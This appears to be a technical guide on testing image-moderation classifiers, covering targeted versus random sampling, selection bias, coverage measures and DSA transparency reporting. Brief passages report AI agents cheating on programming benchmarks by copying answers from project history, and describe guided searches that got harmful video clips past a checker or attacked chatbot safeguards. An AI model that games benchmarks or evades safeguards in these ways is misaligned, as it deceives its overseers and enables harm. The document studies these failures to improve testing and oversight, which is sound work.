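A search that finds one failure can often find many more like it by making small changes. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, count all inputs that reveal the same error as one discovery. With ordinary software, engineers can usually trace two failures to the same faulty line of code. A classifier has no such line, so the tester needs a rule for which failures count as the same, and should choose it before looking at the results.

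A simple rule is to count each original image once, however many altered copies the classifier misses, and to merge images that a similarity tool marks as near-copies. Reviewers can then group the rest by apparent cause, such as mirrored text or a weapon at the edge of the frame. Suppose the 60 targeted misses are copies of 20 images, while the 10 random misses are all different. Targeted testing then produced six times as many misses but found only twice as many distinct failures.

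Near-copies count separately when the purpose is to estimate a failure rate. If a thousand users upload the same harmful picture and the classifier passes it each time, the platform has a thousand misses.

### The break-even rule

Whether targeting is worth its cost depends on two ratios. Let *p*<sub>R</sub> and *p*<sub>T</sub> be the shares of random and targeted inputs that fail, and *c*<sub>R</sub> and *c*<sub>T</sub> the costs of testing one input of each kind. A budget *B* pays for *B*/*c*<sub>R</sub> random tests, which find an average of *Bp*<sub>R</sub>/*c*<sub>R</sub> failures. Targeted tests find *Bp*<sub>T</sub>/*c*<sub>T</sub>. Targeting therefore finds more when:

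*c*<sub>T</sub>/*c*<sub>R</sub> < *p*<sub>T</sub>/*p*<sub>R</sub>

If 6 percent of targeted inputs fail and 1 percent of random ones do, targeting finds more failures per dollar only if each targeted test costs less than six times as much as a random one. At 50 cents per random test, the limit is $3. To compare distinct failures, the tester should use the rate at which each method finds new ones. With the 20 pictures from the example above, the limit falls to twice the cost of a random test, or $1.

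Targeted testing has a cost before labeling begins, because the tester must first score images to find the suspect ones. Suppose scoring 100,000 images costs $100 and each label costs 50 cents under either method. With a budget of $500, the targeted tester has $400 left for 800 labels and finds about 48 misses, while the random tester labels 1,000 images and finds 10. With a budget of $120, the targeted tester can afford only 40 labels and the random tester 240, and each finds about 2.4 misses on average, so random sampling finds more on any smaller budget.

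Targeted images may also cost more to label, because people probably disagree more often about images near the classifier's threshold and may need a third opinion. If every targeted image needed three opinions and every random one needed two, a targeted label would cost 1.5 times as much. This is well below the limit of six, but the extra cost would matter if targeting only doubled the failure rate.

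### When dividing the pool helps

Software engineers were arguing about random testing long before image classifiers were common. The alternative they had in mind was partition testing, in which the tester divides the possible inputs into groups and tests some from each. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, compare the two by the chance of finding at least one failure. With *n* random tests and an overall failure rate *θ*, that chance is:

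1 − (1 − *θ*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *n*<sub>*i*</sub> tests in group *i*, whose failure rate is *θ*<sub>*i*</sub>, it is:

1 − (1 − *θ*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>*n*<sub>1</sub></sup> × (1 − *θ*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>*n*<sub>2</sub></sup> × …

For a fair comparison, the *n*<sub>*i*</sub> have to add up to *n*. The table applies the formulas to 20 tests in the running example. In the last column, the score that marks images as suspect is useless, and all 1,000 misses are among the 90,000 images it didn't mark.

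| How the tester divides 20 tests | Chance of a miss, good score | Chance of a miss, worthless score |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole pool | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| 2 suspect, 18 others | 18.4% | 18.2% |
| 10 suspect, 10 others | 48.5% | 10.6% |
| All suspect | 71.0% | 0% |

Dividing tests among groups in proportion to their size can't do worse than random testing, but it gains almost nothing. With proportional division, the chance of finding no failures depends on the weighted geometric mean of the groups' pass rates. With random testing, it depends on their weighted average, which is never smaller than the geometric mean. An uneven division can gain far more if the extra tests go to groups where failures are more common, but it can do worse than random testing if they go elsewhere.

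That explains a result that surprised engineers at the time. As Hamlet and Taylor recount, Duran and Ntafos simulated partition testing on programs with 25 or 50 groups of inputs, using one test per group. Each group had a 2 percent chance of containing almost only inputs that caused failures. Otherwise, fewer than 5 percent of its inputs did. Partition testing was only slightly better than random testing, and 32 random tests were as effective as 25 partition tests. If each partition test cost even 30 percent more to prepare than a random test, the 32 random tests would have cost less in total.

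Hamlet and Taylor varied the number of groups, the failure rates and the number of tests per group, and random testing remained at least 80 percent as effective as partition testing throughout. The gap widened when they made the groups with high failure rates small, so that random tests seldom reached them. In one set of these simulations, partition testing found a failure 71 percent of the time and random testing 48 percent. But when failures were very unlikely to be in the small groups, the extra tests there were wasted and random testing did better. They concluded that partition testing gains only from sampling more heavily where failures can occur.

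Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, studied when each method does better. According to Böhme and Paul, Weyuker and Jeng concluded that the best groups are those where every input fails or none does. One test per group would then be enough. A tester can't form such groups without already knowing where the classifier fails, but groups of near-copies of one picture come fairly close.

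*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) continued the dispute, arguing that partition testing is useful and that some earlier conclusions about its inefficiency were wrong. Which method does better depends partly on the measure. If 1,000 randomly chosen inputs are labeled and the miss rate is 1 percent, the chance of finding at least one miss is above 99.99 percent, so measuring that chance can't separate the methods. A moderation tester will usually learn more from counting distinct failures.

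### How selection cost limits a perfect method

Böhme and Paul asked how much more time per test a tester should accept for a method that avoids redundant tests. In their model, inputs are divided into groups, and all inputs in a group behave identically. The systematic method tests one input from a new group each time, while random testing may test the same group repeatedly. A random test takes one unit of time and a systematic test takes *c* units.

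With *k* groups of equal size, of which *z* contain an error, the expected numbers of errors found after *n* units of time are:

random: *z*(1 − (1 − 1/*k*)<sup>*n*</sup>)

systematic: *zn*/(*ck*)

Random testing finds new errors quickly at first, then slows down as more of its tests land in groups it has already hit. The systematic method finds them at a steady pace until it has tested every group. Consider an example with 1,000 groups and 15 errors, where each systematic test takes twice as long as a random one. After 800 units of time, random testing has found 8.2 errors and the systematic method has found 6. After 1,600 units, both have found about 12. The systematic method finds the last of the 15 at 2,000 units, when random testing has found about 13.

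So even a perfect method can trail random testing for most of the test if it takes twice as long per input, and a tester who stops early would have done better sampling at random. Böhme and Paul also calculated a time limit for testers who want to cover a given share of all inputs, counting an input as covered once the tester has tried any member of its group. If each random test takes 10 milliseconds, each systematic test has to take less than 41 milliseconds to reach 90 percent coverage first. That limit allows for groups of any size, and it falls to about 26 milliseconds if all the groups are the same size.

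Their remedy is to start with random tests and switch when the systematic method is expected to find more per unit of time. In the example, that happens after about 690 units, when random testing has hit half the groups. Across 24,000 simulations, the combined method did about as well as the better of the two or beat it.

If a person reviews every image, *c* is close to 1, so the limit matters to a moderation tester mainly when the checks are automatic. Starting with random inputs is sensible in both cases, because the tester can also use the first failures to decide what to target.

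### Choosing and scoring on the same draws

A guided search tries many candidates and keeps the one that does best. Some of that candidate's success is luck, so a tester who reports the result used to select it introduces selection bias and overstates how well the candidate works.

Cao and colleagues encountered this problem in their own work. A video generator starts from random noise set by a number called the seed, so the same description produces a different clip when the seed changes. For 32 percent of the harmful ideas, whether a harmful clip got past the checker depended on which of two seeds the generator used. When the researchers scored their search on the same seed they had used to choose the wording, it appeared to succeed on 46.7 percent of the ideas, compared with 11.7 percent for the original wording. They then scored both the chosen and original wordings on four new seeds.

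| How the researchers scored success | Guided search | Original wording |
|---|---|---|
| One clip per idea, on the seed used for choosing | 46.7% | 11.7% |
| At least one success in four clips, on new seeds | 21.1% | 13.8% |
| Share of all clips, on new seeds | 7.5% | 5.3% |

Each idea gets four chances in the middle row, so the fair comparison is between the top and bottom rows. By that comparison, the search is 1.4 times as successful as the original wording, rather than four times.

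The size of the drop is about what luck would produce. If each draw has a 7.5 percent chance of success, the formula for repeated tries gives the best of eight independent draws a chance of:

1 − (1 − 0.075)<sup>8</sup> = 0.46

A search no better than random could therefore reach 46 percent. The figure is 37 percent for 6 candidates and 64 percent for 13, so the observed 46.7 percent is well within the range that repeated drawing can explain.

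But seed reuse may not explain the whole drop. The rate for the original wording also fell by more than half, from 11.7 to 5.3 percent, even though that wording involved no selection. The first run covered 60 ideas and the later one 123, so the first set may have been easier or its seed unusually favourable. The ratio between the two methods' rates is therefore a better guide to the bias than the fall in either rate.

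The remedy is to use one set of seeds for choosing and another for reporting results. In the corrected study, the search could use two seeds, and the researchers scored every method on the same four others. For an image classifier that always gives the same image the same verdict, the equivalent is to choose the method on one set of images and report its results on another. The tester should split the originals before altering them and keep near-copies together. Otherwise, copies of one picture will end up in both sets, and the second set won't be new.

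The same bias affects a tester who compares many rankings. Suppose 20 rankings are equally good, and each finds an average of 50 failures in 1,000 labels. If their results are independent, the best of the 20 will find about 63 by chance. A tester who reports only that ranking will claim it finds about 25% more failures than a typical one, but the gain will disappear on new images.

Selection bias inflates a success rate, but the individual failures are still real. An engineer can learn from each harmful clip that got through on the first seed.

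### Evidence from robots and AI agents

Two recent studies suggest that choosing inputs likely to cause failures is much more useful than choosing varied inputs, though both tested AI systems other than moderation classifiers.

In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) tested four models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. In a simulator, the arm had to pick up one of seven objects, and the test generator chose the object, its position and its orientation. The diversity method generated several random scenes and ran the one least like those already tested. The learned methods added a model that predicted failure from the earlier results. Each method ran 200 scenes, and the researchers repeated every run ten times.

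| Robot model | Random | Diversity only | Best learned method |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| π<sub>0</sub> | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

The percentages are the share of scenes in which the robot failed. Diversity alone added at most 1.5 points, while predicting failures added up to 29.7. OpenVLA failed so often that no method had much room to improve on random choice. The last column shows the best of four learned methods for each model. Picking and scoring the best method on the same runs introduces some selection bias, but probably far too little to explain gains of this size.

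On GR00T-N1.6, failing runs covered 78.2 percent of the possible object positions on the desk under random testing and 83.0 percent under the best learned method, so the extra failures were not just near-copies of others. By the break-even rule, a learned test on this model would be worth running at up to 1.8 times the cost of a random one.

Kanwal and colleagues also write that the success rate of GR00T-N1.6 "dropped from 64.4% to 34.7%". Only the scenes changed, so the drop does not mean the robot got worse, and the estimate from random scenes is still valid.

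In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared expert-guided and random search in tests of chatbot safeguards. They found that both methods ranked the weaknesses of two models in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93), although the experts found roughly ten times as many failures.

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, studied the order in which people should review logged actions of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands. The logs came from three programming benchmarks on which some agents had cheated, for example by copying the answer from a project's history. For each review order, the table gives the position of the first confirmed case of cheating, averaged over ten runs.

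| Review order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Density within one group | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Distance only | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Distance-only ordering picks the action least like those already reviewed. Hodoscope multiplies that distance by a weight that is high for kinds of action common in one group of logs but rare in the others. The groups might be different agents on the same benchmark, or one agent on different tasks. The density-only version also uses distance, but favours kinds of action that are common within the group and ignores the other groups.

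Distance alone had a worse average than random order on all three benchmarks, although the paper's text reports this for only two. Results varied widely between runs, so it is safer to conclude that distance didn't help than that it did harm. It probably didn't help because the cheating formed clusters of similar actions, while a search for variety spends much of its time on isolated oddities.

Hodoscope reached the first case of misbehaviour 6 to 23 times sooner than random order. This measures how soon a reviewer finds one example, not how many kinds of failure they find in total. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage shrinks when the misbehaviour is equally common in every group being compared. A moderation team could try the same idea by comparing this week's approved uploads with last month's and reviewing the kinds of image that have become more common. This would help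 them find a new evasion trick, but not a weakness that users had been exploiting at a steady rate.

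## Measuring coverage and reporting the results

A count of failures is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs the tester tried. Testers use the word "coverage" for at least five different measurements of this, and a test can score high on one and low on another.

### Five meanings of coverage

| What the tester counts | What a high score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Policy categories | The test included every kind of harm the policy names | How often the classifier fails in each category |
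| Content types and groups of people | The test included, for example, drawings, screenshots and people of different ages and skin tones | Whether the classifier treats them equally well |
| Alterations and strengths | The tester tried every alteration on a list, at every listed strength | Alterations that nobody listed |
| Internal model states | The inputs made many parts of the model respond | Whether the verdicts were right |
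| Failures in the pool | The chosen inputs include most of the classifier's mistakes | Mistakes on inputs outside the pool |

The first three are checklists, and they are most useful for exposing gaps. If the row for drawings of self-harm is empty, readers know that nobody tested them. A filled row is weaker evidence, because ten correct verdicts on such drawings are compatible with a miss rate of up to 26 percent.

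Checklists also grow quickly when the tester combines them. Six policy categories, five content types, eight alterations and three strengths make 720 combinations, so 1,000 labels would allow fewer than two images for each. Software engineers often settle for pairwise coverage, where every pair of values appears in at least one test. Here that takes at least 48 images, because each image can cover only one of the 48 pairs of category and alteration. Pairwise coverage can expose a classifier that fails on greyscale pictures of self-harm, but it may miss one that fails only on greyscale drawings of self-harm.

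Comparing a classifier's error rates across groups of people takes far more images than just including each group in the test set. A tester needs about 1,140 acceptable images of each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a false alarm rate of 2 percent for one group and 4 percent for another.

### Neuron coverage

In ordinary software, testers measure coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests have run. A test can't reveal a bug in a line that it never runs, so low coverage means that the tests could be missing bugs. Researchers have applied the same idea to neural networks, which consist of small units called neurons that each output a number. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers on the subject. The assumption is that inputs which exercise more of a model's behaviour are more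 likely to reveal mistakes, but the review lists the connection between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

The simplest version counts a neuron as covered if its output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input:

neuron coverage = neurons covered by at least one input ÷ all neurons

Other versions of neuron coverage count the neurons that were among the most active in their layer, or divide each neuron's usual range of activation into sections and count the sections the inputs reached. A tester can then rank inputs by how much each covers, or build the list by repeatedly adding the input that covers the most new neurons or sections.

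The step-by-step method soon covers every neuron that the full set of images can cover. When Feng and colleagues tried it on 10,000 images of digits, it needed 22 images to do this with a threshold of 0.75, and only one with a threshold of zero. After that, the tester can't use coverage to choose among the remaining images.

On the digits, neuron coverage had an APFD between 0.023 and 0.639, compared with 0.984 for DeepGini and an average of 0.5 for random ordering. DeepGini took less than half a second, while one of the neuron coverage criteria took more than nine hours.

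The lowest score, 0.023, is probably misleading. The criterion that received it, based on the most active neurons, determined the order of at most 86 images. If the other 9,914 had followed in random order, the score would have been close to 0.5. The software may have put the tied images in a fixed order that happened to place the failures last. In the 2022 replication by Weiss and Tonella, a version of the same criterion scored 49.75 percent on clean digits, about what a random order would score.

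The replication supports the broader finding. Its main table has 64 scores for neuron coverage, one for each of eight versions on each of eight test sets. Thirty-one are below the 50 percent expected from a random order, and only 8 are above 55 percent. The best is 70.4 percent, on a test set of digits that included corrupted images, where DeepGini scored 87.8 percent.

A likely reason is that activating a neuron is not like running a line of a program. A program runs only some of its lines on a given input, but an image passes through nearly the whole network. The network's mistakes come from how its neurons' outputs combine, and the same neuron can be active whether the verdict is right or wrong.

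Sometimes high coverage accompanies correct verdicts. On film reviews, ranking by the simplest kind of neuron coverage scored only 26.5 percent. Reversing that order would give 73.5 percent, the same as DeepGini. The model probably responded most strongly to reviews that were easy to classify. Reversing the order wouldn't work reliably, though, because on most other test sets the scores were much closer to 50 percent, so a reversed order would have been hardly better than a random one.

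### Coverage of safety concepts

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, tried to measure only the internal activity that matters for safety. They worked with language models and text prompts. They first gave each model 100 harmful prompts and recorded its hidden states, which are lists of numbers that the model computes between input and output. A statistical method called principal component analysis then found the 64 directions in which these lists varied most. For a new prompt *x*, the activation of direction *j* is:

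*f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*) = *v*<sub>*j*</sub> · (*h*(*x*) − *μ*)

Here *h*(*x*) is the prompt's hidden state, *μ* is the average hidden state of the 100 harmful prompts, and *v*<sub>*j*</sub> is the direction. The simplest of RACC's six criteria is the share of directions that at least one test prompt activates above a minimum. Others use combinations, such as pairs of directions that a single prompt activates. RACC calls the directions safety concepts, though some may reflect differences in topic or wording among the harmful prompts.

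The researchers then added different kinds of prompt to a test set and measured how much coverage rose. The table gives averages over three models for test sets drawn from two collections of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench.

| Prompts added | Neuron coverage, SorryBench | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron coverage, ORBench | RACC, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | +21.6% | +0.8% | +43.3% | +2.7% |
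| Rephrased copies | +7.8% | +1.7% | +21.7% | +6.7% |
| More harmful prompts | +8.8% | +5.8% | +7.9% | +11.0% |
| Successful attacks on the model's safeguards | +9.6% | +7.7% | +12.9% | +17.9% |

Neuron coverage rose more than twice as much for harmless prompts as for successful attacks, so a tester could raise it by adding irrelevant prompts. RACC hardly changed with harmless prompts. When 100 prompts came from ten categories of harm instead of two, RACC rose by 52 percent, while neuron coverage rose by only 1 percent.

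RACC was also better at ordering prompts. In one test, half of the candidates were rephrased copies or harmless prompts, and the aim was to select the others first. RACC's best criteria scored 0.667 on SorryBench, compared with 0.340 for neuron coverage. The published tables don't include a random order, but it should score about 0.5 because half of the candidates were useful, which would make neuron coverage worse than chance.

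A prompt can be useful without making the model fail. In a second test, 70 percent of the candidates were failed attacks. Halfway through the list, RACC had found an average of 110 to 115 successful attacks, depending on the criteria, compared with 89 for neuron coverage.

These results don't show that the method would work on image classifiers. The method also needs access to the model's hidden states, which most outside testers don't have, and it depends on the harms that the tester thought of at the start. RACC's score was 25 percent lower when the test prompts came from different categories than the original harmful prompts. A test that found serious failures in a category missing from the original 100 prompts might therefore get little credit for them.

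### Failure coverage

Failure coverage is the share of a pool's failures that a selected subset contains. In the running example, the 10,000 suspect images contain 600 of the pool's 1,000 misses, so their failure coverage is 60 percent, although their failure rate is only 6 percent.

*What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) used failure coverage to study which images are worth testing under real conditions. Rephotographing images from a screen or a printed page takes time, so the researchers wanted to predict which ones a classifier would then get wrong. They tested 44 general image classifiers, not moderation systems.

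For each classifier, the researchers kept only the images it classified correctly in their original form. They made 18 digitally corrupted versions of each image and averaged the probabilities the classifier gave to the correct class. They then ranked the images from lowest average to highest. The table shows the share of failures among the first 20 percent of images when the new photographs were of fairly good quality.

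| Ranking | Photographed from a screen | Photographed from a print |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 18 corrupted versions | 67% | 45% |
| Average over 18 versions with changed geometry or brightness | 60% | 37% |
| Confidence on the original image | 58% | 36% |
| Random | 20% | 20% |

Selecting images by confidence alone found nearly three times as many failures as random selection for screens and nearly twice as many for prints. Using the corrupted versions added another 9 percentage points in both cases. The 20 percent budget did not include the computation needed to run the classifier on 18 more versions of every image.

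The gain depended on each image's own score. When the researchers gave each image the score of another image from the same class, the chance that the ranking put a failing image ahead of a correctly classified one fell from about 85 to 55 percent for screens and from about 80 to 58 percent for prints. With a random ranking, the chance would be 50 percent.

Under the worst printing conditions, the ranking was hardly better than chance. Even a perfect ranking would have had low failure coverage there, because failures were so common. If 80 percent of the images in a pool fail, the first 20 percent of the ranking can contain at most a quarter of the failures. This makes it hard to compare failure coverage between pools with very different failure rates.

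The measure also requires a fully labelled pool, because the tester has to know the total number of failures. The researchers had the correct class for every image and a verdict on every new photograph. Someone testing a platform's uploads has no such labels, so they can only estimate failure coverage by dividing the number of failures found by the estimated number in the pool.

In the running example, a random sample of 1,000 images gives an estimate of between about 540 and 1,830 total misses. If a separate targeted sample finds 60 misses, its failure coverage is between about 3 and 11 percent. A tester could calculate an exact figure on a labelled benchmark instead, but it would apply only to that benchmark.

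### Estimating unseen kinds of failure

A tester may also want to know whether further searching would reveal new kinds of failure or only more examples of known ones. Suppose reviewers sort the 60 targeted misses into 12 kinds, such as mirrored text or a weapon at the edge of the frame, and 5 of the kinds appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind:

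chance of a new kind = kinds seen once ÷ failures seen = 5/60, or about 8 percent

We can see why this works by removing each of the 60 failures in turn and checking whether its kind still appears among the other 59. It does for 55 of them. Each of the remaining 5 is the only example of its kind, so it would have been new to a tester who had seen only the other 59.

With so few failures, the estimate is rough. Its standard error is about 5 percentage points if 2 of the 12 kinds appear exactly twice. The statistician Anne Chao's estimator gives a rough minimum for the number of kinds still unseen. It squares the number of kinds seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice, which here gives 25/4, or about six. The tester could therefore have missed at least half as many kinds as they have found, even though each new failure has only an 8 percent chance of revealing a new kind.

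The 8 percent applies only if the tester keeps drawing suspect images at random. In the running example, 400 of the 1,000 misses are outside the suspect group, and they may include kinds of failure that never occur within it. A tester who switches to random uploads or altered images needs a new count. The estimate also doesn't work for failures found by labelling from the top of a ranking, because images further down may fail for different reasons.

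Reviewers have to decide in advance how finely to divide failures into kinds. If they split weapons at the edge of the frame into guns, knives and clubs, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise. Near-copies cause the opposite error, because ten copies of one picture add nine failures of a kind already seen and make the search look more complete than it is.

### What public figures leave out

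Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires online services to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform. According to the European Commission, most services must report at least once a year and very large platforms twice.

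Since July 2025, providers that publish transparency reports under the EU's Digital Services Act have had to use a common template. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out this template, which has a separate section for automated moderation and its accuracy.

In their paper on the law, Wei and colleagues object that "accuracy" is too vague, because the law doesn't specify what content to test or where the correct verdicts should come from. Plain accuracy is also unsuitable when little of the content is harmful. In AWS's example, 50 of 10,000 images are harmful. The classifier gets 98.45 percent of verdicts right, but a system that approved every image would get 99.5 percent right.

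*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports to use the template, which cover the second half of 2025. It found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight of the large platforms it studied, including Facebook, TikTok, X and YouTube.

They compared the reports with a public EU database where platforms must record each moderation decision that affects a user. The eight platforms had submitted 630 million records for those six months. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days. On a typical day when it did submit records, the average delay after a decision was about 31 days.

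Even a complete database of moderation decisions would not show a classifier's miss rate, because a platform records no decision when harmful content goes unnoticed. Outsiders also can't use it to check for false alarms, because the records don't identify the posts.

Platforms publish several other figures that look like error rates. Each leaves out something that a tester would want to know.

| Published figure | Denominator | What it leaves out |
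|---|---|---|
| Removals reversed on appeal | All removals, or all appeals | Mistaken removals that nobody appealed, and harmful content that stayed up |
| Removed content that the platform found before users reported it | All removed content | Harmful content that nobody removed |
| Prevalence, or the share of views that showed violating content | All sampled views | Harmful uploads that the platform removed before anyone saw them |

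Appeals can still give a useful warning. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* looks at a spike in Meta's enforcement and uses the number of appeals and how many succeeded to check whether Meta had started blocking more innocent posts.

A reported error rate depends on the denominator. If a platform removes a million posts, receives 20,000 appeals and reverses 8,000 of the removals, it can report an error rate of 0.8 percent of removals or 40 percent of appeals. If the reversals were right, at least 0.8 percent of the removals were mistakes. The 40 percent figure probably overstates the error rate across all removals, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

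Prevalence depends on much more than the classifier. Suppose users upload 10,000 violating images and the classifier misses 1,000, which get 500 views each. The miss rate is 10 percent, and on a platform with a billion total views, prevalence is 0.05 percent. If the platform shows the missed images to half as many people, prevalence halves but the miss rate stays the same. Prevalence is a good measure of what users see, but a customer can't use it to choose a classifier.

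HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, found that before the common template, platforms often listed moderation decisions, complaints and automatic deletions as separate totals within a report. Readers could not tell how many complaints concerned automatic deletions.

Independent auditors can check some things that outsiders can't. In a law journal article, Zornetta (2026) calls the audits that Article 37 requires one of the act's most significant innovations, because platforms' own claims have long been impossible to verify. To check a published error rate, an auditor should ask for the sampling method and the original labels, then have other reviewers relabel a random part of the sample.

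### A model report

The table shows how a tester could report results from the running example after labelling two separate samples of 1,000 images. The numbers are invented and match the expected results.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Version and test dates; blocks images that score 0.5 or higher |
| Policy | The platform's image policy, with its version number |
| Input pool | 100,000 images that the policy prohibits, from one week of uploads |
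| Oracle | Two human reviewers, with a third for disagreements and a second check of every miss |
| Random sample | 1,000 images drawn uniformly from the pool; 10 misses |
| Pool failure rate | 1.0%, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 1.8% |
| Targeted sample | 1,000 images drawn at random from the 10,000 that a risk score marked as suspect |
| Targeted failures | 60 misses; not an estimate of the pool's failure rate |
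| Kinds of targeted failure | 12, of which 5 appeared once; about an 8% chance that the next miss found this way is of a new kind |
| Failure coverage of the targeted sample | About 6%, with a range of 3 to 11% |
| Not tested | False alarms, video, deliberately altered images, and uploads from other weeks |

The pool failure rate and the targeted failures need separate lines because a combined percentage doesn't measure how often the classifier fails on real uploads. The two samples together contain 70 misses in 2,000 labels, or 3.5 percent, but half of those images were chosen at random and half because they were suspect.

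The tester can still combine the two samples by weighting them correctly. The estimate from all 2,000 labels is also 1.0 percent, with a standard error of about 0.21 percentage points instead of 0.31, which is about as precise as a uniform sample of 2,000 images. If the tester reports this estimate, it should have its own line with an explanation of the weights. The confidence interval would be approximate, because only about 4 of the 70 misses come from outside the suspect group and each of them has a large weight.

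For every labelled image, the tester should also record which sample it came from, its chance of selection, the classifier's score and each reviewer's verdict. If the platform later changes its threshold, someone can recalculate the failure rate without labelling the images again.
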